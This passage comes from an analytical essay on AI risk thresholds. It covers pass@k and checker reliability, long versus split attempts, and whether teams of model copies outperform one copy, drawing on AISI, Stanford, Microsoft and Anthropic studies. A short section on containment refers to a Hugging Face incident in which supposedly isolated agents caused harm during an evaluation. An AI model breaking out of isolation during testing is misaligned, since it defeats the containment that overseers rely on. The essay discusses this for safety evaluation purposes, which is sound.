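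The frameworks include some protection against this. Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes, and the company says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels so that models do not reach those levels unnoticed between assessments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended that Anthropic use larger samples and more detailed answer options in its staff surveys, and publish more evidence that could reveal acceleration early.

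In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the polls very little weight because employees put little effort into their answers, and because making individuals faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

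For AI research, the models' total effect on progress may give an earlier warning than tests of whether an agent can replace a researcher, even though the effect takes months to measure. METR's review pointed out that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, and Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. Its researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, yet its progress has sped up considerably. A laboratory that waited for a model that could replace its staff would have missed this acceleration.

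### Testing before deployment

Another difficulty is that nobody can observe the effect of a million copies before running them. For AI research, a company can partly address this by observing the effect internally, often before any public release. Google argues that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence. But the same problem applies to internal use, which has to begin before the company can measure anything. OpenAI's framework partly accounts for this danger by requiring safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

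A developer could also increase the number of copies in stages, for example from 100 to 1,000 and then to 10,000, and stop if the group started to do things a smaller one could not. Tomašev and colleagues propose simulated markets in which agents trade and cooperate without direct access to the internet, financial systems or essential infrastructure, and in which people check any output that would affect the outside world. They also want several layers of defence in case one fails. The Hugging Face incident shows the need for these, because it happened during an evaluation with supposedly isolated agents. A test of many copies can therefore cause the harm it was meant to predict.

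A measure of the model alone avoids these problems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later proposal for common limits on AI systems, in which OpenAI favours using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and a developer can calculate it before putting any copies to work. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't depend on the number of copies, so a developer with enough chips could keep adding copies even if a limit on perplexity restricted how strong each one became.

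## Whether many attempts help when the answers cannot be checked

The first two views differ on the value of a right answer that the user cannot tell apart from wrong ones. If a model is right in two of a hundred attempts, pass@100 counts the question as solved, but a user who needs one answer may pick one of the 98 wrong ones.

### How good a checker has to be

Suppose a model is right with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others. A checker passes every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, and the user submits the first answer that passes. On each attempt, the chance of a right answer that passes is p, and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is (1 − p)f. The chance that the submitted answer is right is therefore

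p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If a checker passes 5% of wrong answers (f = 0.05), the chance that a passing answer is right is 99% when p = 0.9, 83% when p = 0.2 and 29% when p = 0.02. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. Extra attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is right.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a more general version, for a limited number of attempts and for checkers that also reject some right answers. If the checker passes a share τ of right answers, each attempt has a chance s = τp + (1 − p)f of producing an answer that passes. The chance of submitting a right answer after N attempts is then

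(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling, is a limit that no number of attempts can exceed. The table applies the formula to a hard question, with p = 0.02, f = 0.05 and τ = 1.

| Attempts | At least one answer is right | User submits a right answer | User submits a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% | 36% |
| 100 | 87% | 29% | 71% |
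| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 29% | 71% |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the chance of getting at least one right answer by almost 70 percentage points, but it raises the chance of submitting a right answer by only 14. The chance of submitting a wrong answer roughly doubles.

Accepted answers are reliable only if f, the share of wrong answers the checker passes, is much smaller than p, the share of attempts that are right. For an accepted answer to be 90% likely to be right, the checker can pass only about 1 in 440 wrong answers when p = 0.02, and only about 1 in 9,000 when p = 0.001. People make thousands of attempts when right answers are rare, so they need the most accurate checkers in those cases.

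Rejecting right answers is a less serious fault in a checker than passing wrong ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out that a user whose checker never passes a wrong answer can keep making attempts until a right one gets through. But if the checker also passes wrong answers, rejecting right ones does harm that more attempts cannot undo. In the example above, rejecting half of the right answers would lower the ceiling from 29% to 17%.

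### Producing right answers and selecting them

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed early on that repeated attempts can produce a correct answer far more often than common selection methods can pick it out. They made up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured pass@k, which they call "coverage". On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the coverage of the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They then selected one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

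The results looked much better where software could check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. But Brown and colleagues used the same tests to pick out the successes and to grade them, so a faulty fix that passed the tests counted as a success. A programmer with a new bug may also have no test that detects it.

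Coverage can include lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems in one attempt and 57% in at least one of 10,000 attempts. Only the final answer had to be right, so guessing probably accounts for some of these successes. On competitive programming, where an answer is a working program, no Pythia model solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen too little code in training.

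A majority vote needs no checker, but it fails when a wrong answer is the most common one. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of voting approaches a limit as attempts are added, and that this limit depends on how the model's answers are distributed. If a reward model weights the votes, the limit also depends on the reward model's scores, and is higher if right answers tend to score above wrong ones.

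If each attempt at a question has a 20% chance of being right (p = 0.2), an answer accepted by the 5% checker is right 83% of the time, whether the wrong answers are all the same or all different. With enough attempts, majority voting is right almost 100% of the time if every wrong answer is rarer than the right one, but almost 0% if one wrong answer comes up 25% of the time. Voting also requires answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers, and two correct programs or research plans may have almost no lines in common.

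### When the checker makes mistakes

Unit tests are better than a vote, but they also pass some wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues measured this on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems from the Codex paper. They made at least 200 attempts per problem with each model and used the original tests as the checker. They then ran the passing programs on HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests, and counted only those that passed again as correct.

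Programs from weaker models more often passed the original tests but failed the larger set. For some of these models, even a program that had passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could close the gap. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests, so better tests would shrink it. The models are old and the problems easy by current standards, but the limit on what repeated attempts can achieve doesn't depend on either.

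Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm a wrong program can do, giving one point for each correct program and subtracting up to eight for each faulty one that passed. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

A small example shows why there is a best number of attempts. Suppose that a model has a 90% chance per attempt on half of its tasks and a 2% chance on the other half, and that its user can't tell which are which. The checker passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and a wrong submission loses as much as a right one gains. Most of the easy tasks pass on the first attempt, and most of the remaining easy ones pass on the second. By the third, nearly all the tasks left are hard ones, and 71% of the answers that pass on those are wrong, so the user does best to stop after two attempts.

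Another option is to ask more judges, but judges that are language models tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to MATH-500, a subset of MATH, fooled at least six of eight such judges. A majority vote can even be less reliable than a single judge. Suppose, with invented figures, that each judge passes a right answer 90% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 40% are plausible enough to fool each judge 70% of the time, and the rest fool nobody. If p = 0.2, 45% of the answers that a single judge passes are right. A large panel that decides by majority would pass every right answer but also every plausible wrong one, so only 38% of the answers it passes would be right.

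Adding judges lowers the ceiling if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Iyengar found that this happened with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Adding a second model to produce answers has a similar problem. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems correlated at 0.80, so the second model mostly failed on the same problems as the first.

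### The AI Security Institute's experiment

These studies mostly used small or old models. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI ran the most relevant test on recent models in June 2026. Their main experiment used Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026.

The researchers chose five benchmarks. TerminalBench has tasks at a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Pro has repairs to real software. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, and HealthBench contains medical conversations that graders score against doctors' criteria. Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge in many fields. They removed its multiple-choice questions because a model that can answer repeatedly could try each option.

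All the models ran in the same simple agent program, which summarised earlier text when it grew too long. Each attempt was limited to 5 to 30 million tokens and 999 answers. After each answer, the program prompted the model to refine it or try something different. The attempt ended if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

There were two conditions, with five attempts per task in each. Without feedback, the model was told only that its answer "has been saved". With feedback, it was told whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. The table shows how many percentage points later submissions added to the share of tasks solved by the first submission, averaged over the six models.

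| Benchmark | Tasks | Token limit per attempt | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 5 million | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 30 million | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 10 million | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 10 million | +8.4 | +12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 10 million | +5.3 | +7.5 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission with feedback raised the share of successful attempts from about 24% to just under 50%. Feedback also made a statistically significant difference on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks. One likely reason is that a model can often test a program or a calculation for itself, so it gains less from being told the result. It can't test its answer to an obscure question about history or chemistry in the same way, so it needs feedback to know that it should keep looking.

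McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. The 9.3-point gain without feedback therefore measures coverage, and a user who sees only the last answer would benefit less. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, the results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it. In a small trial, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

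The study also included results from two hacking tests: a set of 71 separate challenges and "The Last Ones", the simulated company network. AISI had collected these results earlier, always with feedback, so they don't show how much the feedback helped.

### One long attempt or ten shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues then used the same data to compare one attempt that could use all of a fixed token budget with ten independent attempts that each got a tenth of it. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The table gives the results at each benchmark's token limit, and the total budget at which ten attempts overtook one.

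| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts | Ten overtake one at |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

A short attempt is useless if it ends before the model has made progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the token budget into ten attempts worked better once each attempt had about 22,000 tokens. Software repair takes much more reading and testing, and splitting helped only when each attempt had more than 2 million tokens. Below that, splitting the budget would have made the models look worse.

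The comparison again assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt. This assumption is reasonable for software repairs with good tests, but the gain there was under three points. The two largest gains came on medical conversations and expert questions, where users would find it hardest to tell which of ten answers was right.

The 28-point gain on HealthBench may also come partly from grading errors. When McFadyen and colleagues compared their automatic grader with two stronger ones, it overrated 17% of answers by more than a fifth of the full score and underrated 18% by as much. They argue that these errors cancel out. They would in an average score, but the result for ten attempts is the best score of the ten, and more attempts mean more chances of an overrated answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader passed only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, so that result is much more reliable.

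On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter attempts. The six models form 15 pairs, and the newer model gained less in 13 of them on TerminalBench. On SWE-Bench Pro, it gained less in only 10, which could easily be chance. Newer models may gain less partly because they are better and have fewer unsolved tasks left. But on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten shorter attempts than with one long one, so they were also getting more out of a long attempt.

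The FrontierMath results rest on only twelve tasks, so each task is worth more than eight points and the average gain of 2.8 points is about a third of a task. Newer models may also have seen some of these problems in training, because the problems are public. The researchers used only one agent program, and a different one might change the balance between long and short attempts. They didn't run this comparison on the hacking tests, but AISI's finding that no model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens gives a partial answer for that test. If 100 million tokens had been split into ten equal attempts, all ten would have failed, while a single attempt with the full 100 million might have succeeded.

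### Why a second try often repeats the first

One long attempt often has no advantage over several independent ones, even though the model can learn from its earlier answers. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) investigates why. In its experiments, models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered mathematics and programming problems up to eight times, either independently or in sequence with earlier answers in view. Independent answers gave better results.

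They tested three explanations. The first was that independent answers benefit from a vote or other selection at the end, but giving the sequences the same selection did not close the gap, and a perfect checker sometimes widened it. The second was that longer inputs confuse the model, but placing up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a problem did no harm. The third was that answers written in sequence are less varied, and this difference did appear. Models that could see their earlier work thought for less time and produced more similar solutions. In one case, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth answers to a problem whose answer is 735, with almost the same reasoning.

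AISI's newer models behaved similarly. Without feedback, more than 90% of attempts on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. Independent attempts avoid this because each starts afresh. But Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of answers rather than tokens, and the models thought less when answering in sequence, which may explain some of the gap. Their work was also finished before September 2025, and AISI's results suggest that the gap has narrowed since then.

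The value of longer reasoning can depend on whether a checker is available. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) made an older model skip its written reasoning. With around 3,500 tokens per attempt, the model did better with reasoning on a single attempt, but better without it when given two or more. On formal proofs, many quick attempts with a proof checker beat long reasoning while using a quarter of the tokens. Without a checker, Ma and colleagues selected the answer in which the model was most confident, which worked well only on some tasks.

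### Which thresholds can use pass@k

Pass@k is a fair measure for a threshold if the people the threshold concerns could make k attempts and recognise a success. The measure works best for formal proofs. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step, so f is practically zero and a success on the ten-thousandth attempt is as good as one on the first. Somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but only once, however many attempts follow.

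Pass@k suits intrusion fairly well because attackers can easily recognise a success, except where a failed attempt would alert the defenders. It is less suitable for finding flaws than for exploiting them, because if a model reports a thousand suspected flaws, a person must sort through them unless the model also demonstrates each one with a working attack.

For ordinary programming, whether many attempts help depends on the tests available. To apply a threshold for autonomous software work, evaluators could let the system choose among k attempts using the tests a real user would have, then grade its choice with a fuller set that neither the model nor the selector has seen. Stroebl and colleagues used two sets of tests in this way. The score would usually be lower than pass@k, and the difference would show how much depends on better tests. Estimating this doesn't always require a large study.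 Iyengar measured success and error rates on a set of trial tasks, with about 8 to 64 attempts per task, and used them to plan how to split a budget between attempts and checks. On new tasks, these plans came within 0.8 points of the best possible ones.

In biology, a novice who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones has f = 1, so the formula gives p, the same success rate as a single attempt. For an expert who would be fooled by only 5% of wrong answers, a 20% success rate becomes 83%. Pass@k is therefore a poor measure for a threshold about helping novices, but a more reasonable one for skilled groups with their own laboratories. The 25.2-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from feedback that a novice would not have.

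Open-ended research includes work of both kinds. If the goal is to make a program run faster, a model can try a thousand changes and measure each one. But most new ideas have to be tested by experiments whose results depend partly on chance. Researchers who accept results at the usual 5% significance level are using a checker with f = 0.05. If 2% of a model's ideas work and the experiments detect all of those, only 29% of the accepted ideas work. Repeating each successful experiment once, with independent errors, would raise this to 89%, but each repetition uses laboratory time or computation that could have gone to another idea. Experiments of this kind also cannot settle which questions are worth studying. For that part of research, a threshold has to be based on what the model chooses in one attempt or on what its choices eventually lead to.

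## Whether a team of copies does more than one copy or only works faster

Unlike isolated attempts, copies that exchange messages can use each other's discoveries. If communication only saves time, a tester can learn what a thousand copies could do by running one copy for longer, so testing a single copy misses little. If a team can finish tasks that no single run could finish, however long it lasted, then a test of one copy misses a capability even with a large budget.

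A single computer could produce the same work as a team of ten copies by running them in turn, a few minutes at a time, keeping their texts separate and passing messages between them. It would take about ten times as long as running them all at once. Any advantage of a team other than speed must therefore come from dividing the work among separate texts. The practical question is whether one copy with one continuous text can match the team when both use the same total compute.

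### What helps a team and what hurts it

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin argues for giving copies separate texts, based on experiments at Cursor, a company that sells programming tools. A copy that builds a large program alone has to keep the overall plan and the current detail in one text, and Lin thinks it tends to lose track of one of them. Cursor's system has planners, which divide up the goal and never write code, and workers, which write code and never plan. Lin suspects that this separation helps the system more than parallel work does.

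Cursor tested the system by having it rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models used, and all the configurations later passed 100%. But Cursor was comparing the new team with an older team. It also ran two models alone, but it graded those runs only informally and expects that both did well. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how poor coordination hurts a team than of whether a team can do more than one copy. With Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits in under two hours and wrote three separate packages for the same database language. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours.

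Copies of one model are especially likely to duplicate work because they tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. This tendency also makes copies worse at checking each other's work. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

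Teams can also lose information that a single copy would use. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one of them knew favoured the better one. After discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other Claude models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single copy with all the facts chose the better option almost every time.

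### One copy against five kinds of team

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) provides the most direct evidence in favor of a single copy. The Stanford researchers gave one copy and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. They used two sets of questions that require linking several facts. The table shows average accuracy for four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families.

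| Arrangement | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Workers in sequence | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Different roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Separate answers and a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, no arrangement has room for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens the single copy is more accurate than every team, and at 10,000 three of the teams are almost as accurate as the single copy. The models did not have to use all the tokens they were allowed, and the single copy reached its accuracy with far fewer than the teams used.

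Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single copy's text, and M the messages that team members pass on. Since the members derive M from C, a result called the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anyone who has C could write the messages M and then do whatever the team would have done with them. The best possible predictor that sees C therefore makes no more errors than the best possible one that sees only M.

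The proof is sound, but it covers ideal predictors with unlimited skill. The statement of a mathematics problem already determines the answer, so a model that fails to solve it lacks computation or insight rather than information. Real models also use long texts imperfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single copy still did better than the workers running in sequence, but at 70% the workers were clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics did not put the workers ahead.

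The Stanford results come from text questions that a model could answer without tools in a few thousand tokens. A project that takes days produces far more text than fits in a model's context window, and team members can run experiments that bring in new facts. The results are therefore evidence against using teams for short questions, but we can infer little from them about long projects.

### A game that only teams finished

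In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley studied longer tasks in which agents could see whether they were making progress. They used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules, controls and goal without instructions. Each game has 6 to 10 levels. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve the games easily.

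The team had no manager and no fixed roles. Its members shared a log of findings and failures, and each had to declare a different approach before starting. Members were supposed to adopt another member's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then to keep some variation of their own. These rules were meant to let discoveries spread without making everyone do the same thing.

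Park and colleagues ran each game 64 times with a single copy and 20 times with each size of team. Teams of three finished 4.6% of games on average, while three isolated copies would have finished 1.4% between them. For five copies, the figures were 8.0% and 2.2%. On the game LP85, all 64 single runs failed, but teams of five succeeded in 13 of 20 runs.

Communication clearly helped the team of five copies on LP85. A single copy had no successes in 64 runs, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, the upper 95% confidence limit. At that rate, five isolated copies would have a 21% chance of at least one success, far below the team's 65%, but 33 isolated copies would have a 79% chance. The result therefore doesn't show that isolated copies could never finish the game.

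Park and colleagues calculate that 33 isolated copies would match the average result of a team of five. The isolated copies would be more reliable on some games and the team on others. On two of the games, a single copy succeeded in 1 of 64 runs, so a group of 33 would finish each game about 52% of the time, compared with 20% and 15% for the teams. The teams make up the difference on LP85, where the isolated copies would have no chance by the same calculation.

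The comparison also doesn't include one long run by a single copy with the team's combined budget. Each copy had a limited number of moves per level, so a team of five could make five times as many moves as a single copy. Perhaps one copy with all those moves would have finished LP85 too. The teams also wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of isolated copies, although isolated copies would have needed 4.9 times as many tokens as a team of five to match its results. Below about 400,000 output tokens per copy, the isolated copies did better, because the benefits of coordinating did not yet outweigh the extra work it took.

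Teamwork also helped outside games. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping it at least 99.4% accurate. The best team reduced it to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best isolated copy and 2,461 for the best known human solution. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents often cannot tell which of two unfinished solutions is better, a team of two did no better than two independent attempts. Park and colleagues conclude that communication helps most when agents have plenty of compute and a reliable measure of progress.

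A team can also look better because it has more freedom. Anthropic had 45 communicating copies of Claude Mythos Preview search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while isolated copies found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about ten flaws per million tokens for the team and three for the isolated copies. But the isolated copies had instructions to search only the core code, and about half of the team's finds were elsewhere. Within the core code, both methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The team also missed 9 of the 21 flaws the isolated copies found, so even its much larger search did not uncover everything the model could find.

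### Ten copies or a hundred

If some communication between copies helps, larger teams might help more. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to use 100 copies for 12 hours each: 100 isolated runs, one team of 100, and ten separate teams of ten. The copies, all of the small model Qwen3.8-27B, worked on 12 automatically scored tasks, including formal proofs, faster programs for graphics chips and a browser exploit. Team members shared a forum, and the best result counted.

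Ten teams of ten beat 100 isolated copies on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their average advantage across all 12 was 27%. They also beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. The table shows four of the twelve comparisons with isolated copies, including the one where the teams did worst.

| Task | One copy, average score | One team of ten, average score | Best of ten teams compared with best of 100 copies |
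|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying points in a network (0–100) | 52.1 | 79.0 | +17% |
| Formal proof of Carleson's theorem (0–100) | 3.5 | 23.2 | +188% |
| Browser exploit (0–16) | 3.75 | 5.40 | +17% |
| Kimi-Linear chip program (speed) | 0.724 | 1.334 | −8% |

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent runs is

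μ + σa_N,

where a_N is the expected highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It rises slowly, from 1.54 for ten draws to 2.51 for a hundred. On the network task, single copies had a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82 (52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51). Teams of ten had a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92 (79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54). A single team of 100 counts as one draw and can expect only its own mean.

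The model correctly predicts whether teams or isolated copies do better on 9 of the 12 tasks. It works less well where many runs fail or reach the maximum score. The evidence on very large teams is also limited, with only one to five runs of each size. Average scores fell on all four tasks when teams grew from 64 to 100 copies, but the forum's index listed only new and unread posts at both sizes, so a better forum might have prevented some of the decline.

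The study includes one direct comparison between a team and a longer single run. On the network task, a copy that worked for 12 hours averaged 52.7 points, barely above its 52.0 after 6 hours. Two communicating copies that worked for 6 hours each, also 12 hours in total, gained about 5 points. But under the normal model, the better of two isolated six-hour runs would gain nearly 7 points if they varied as much as the longer runs. So the second attempt alone could explain the two-copy team's whole advantage. Communication made a clearer difference with ten copies, where one team averaged 79.0 and the best of ten isolated copies averaged 69.1.

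The teams' organisation mattered as well as their size. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all the work and collected all the reports, teams did worse than isolated copies on three tasks, partly because workers had to wait for the manager. Cursor's planners and workers also form a hierarchy, but they were building one large program whose parts had to fit together, whereas each member of Wang and colleagues' teams could try to improve the whole solution.

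A team can also make up for a weaker model. A team of ten copies of Qwen, the small model, cost about as much as one or two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. At equal cost, teams of Qwen copies beat five isolated copies of Sol on four of eight tasks. A threshold based on one copy would not reflect this, which matters most for models with published weights.

Fairly small teams also did well in Anthropic's own measurements. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten, according to Understanding AI, a technology newsletter. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. A hundred agents use 200 agent-hours in two hours, while ten agents would take twenty hours to use as many. On tasks like these, a tester who ran ten copies for long enough would see most of what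 a hundred could do, but would underestimate how quickly a hundred could do it.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest known team of agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It asks whether solutions to the equations that describe how fluids move always stay smooth in three dimensions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved it with an unreleased model. About 10,000 agents worked at the same time during an 88-hour run, according to the futurist Ramez Naam in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent if none of it was wasted.

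The Clay Mathematics Institute considers awarding a prize only after a proof has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. The proof cannot have met those conditions yet. Even if the proof is correct, the run had no comparison group. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence that the proof needed 10,000 agents, as Understanding AI reports. He said a thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because it would be so expensive.

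Brown gave most of the credit to the model, saying "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He has led OpenAI's public discussion of teams of agents, so he has little reason to understate their contribution. But his figure is a judgement, and it may not be possible to split the credit between the model and the team. If a weaker model would have failed with 10,000 agents, and the new model would have failed alone, the result needed both the new model and the team. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the new model with fewer agents and an older model with 10,000.

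### How much faster a larger team works

Economists describe the gain from extra workers with the parallelisation exponent, λ. If N workers finish a task N^λ times as fast as one, they use N^(1 − λ) times as much total labour. Doubling the team halves the time if λ = 1, with no wasted effort, and saves no time if λ = 0. Economists also call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because workers who get in each other's way lower it.

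Understanding AI reports that Toby Ord estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, which he considers in line with economists' estimates for human teams. If λ is 0.5, a hundred agents would finish a task 10 times as fast as one agent but do 10 times as much work in total. If it is 0.7, they would finish 25 times as fast and do 4 times as much work. The table applies the same range to the Navier–Stokes run, only as an illustration.

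| λ | Speed of 100 agents | Total work of 100 agents | Speed of 10,000 agents | Time for one agent to match the 88-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10 times | 100 times | About 1 year |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 4 times | 630 times | About 6 years |
| 1 | 100 times | The same | 10,000 times | About 100 years |

The last column assumes that one agent could finish the work, and it applies an estimate for one model to a different model and a very large team. The times would be much shorter if a fixed share of the work had to be done in order and the rest could be divided perfectly. This assumption fits the same speeds for 100 agents, which work 10 times as fast as one agent if that share is 9% and 25 times as fast if it is 3%. But 10,000 agents would then be only 11 to 33 times as fast as one, and one agent would need between six weeks and four months to match the run. Measurements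 of small teams therefore aren't enough to determine how much a very large team gains.

A single λ also describes only the time needed to reach a given result, so it is most useful for tasks that both a single agent and a team can finish. If a single agent stops improving before it reaches that result, as the single copies on the network task seemed to, no amount of extra time will let it match the team.

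### More copies and faster research

In AI research, working faster can increase capability, because the work produces the next model. Brown did not rule out that teams of copies could triple the speed of this research. At that speed, a laboratory would finish a year's research in four months, even if no team ever solved a problem that one copy couldn't. How much each additional copy speeds up research is therefore a central question for anyone who expects AI to improve itself.

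Naam thinks adding agents helps very little with the hardest problems. He accepts that more agents solve many problems sooner, but argues that the difficulty of the problems they can solve rises much more slowly. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents, and with an exponent of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Under a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. If ten agents scored 5 points more than one, 10,000 agents would score 20 points more than one. Naam reads the best evidence on large teams as showing logarithmic gains or worse, which he considers too weak for AI to keep accelerating its own improvement.

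Naam also notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Taken alone, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.1. But experiments also need chips and time, which may have limited how many could be run even as token use grew. Researchers may also have used some of the tokens to improve their experiments rather than to run more of them.

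Some forecasts of rapid self-improvement assume much larger gains. According to Naam, a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast if the current level of software stays fixed, which implies an exponent of about 1.4. If that exponent held up to a hundredfold increase in labour, progress would be about 570 times as fast. With Ord's range for λ, doubling the number of agents would make work only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

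Ord's figure describes how quickly a team completes a task, while the one Naam attributes to Chan and colleagues describes the pace of a whole field. "Effective" labour may also rise because researchers become more capable, rather than because copies are added. Still, an exponent above 1 means that each additional researcher contributes more than the one before. None of the experiments with large teams shows this. Park and colleagues did find that the advantage of teams over isolated copies grew between teams of three and five, but that is weak evidence about teams of millions.

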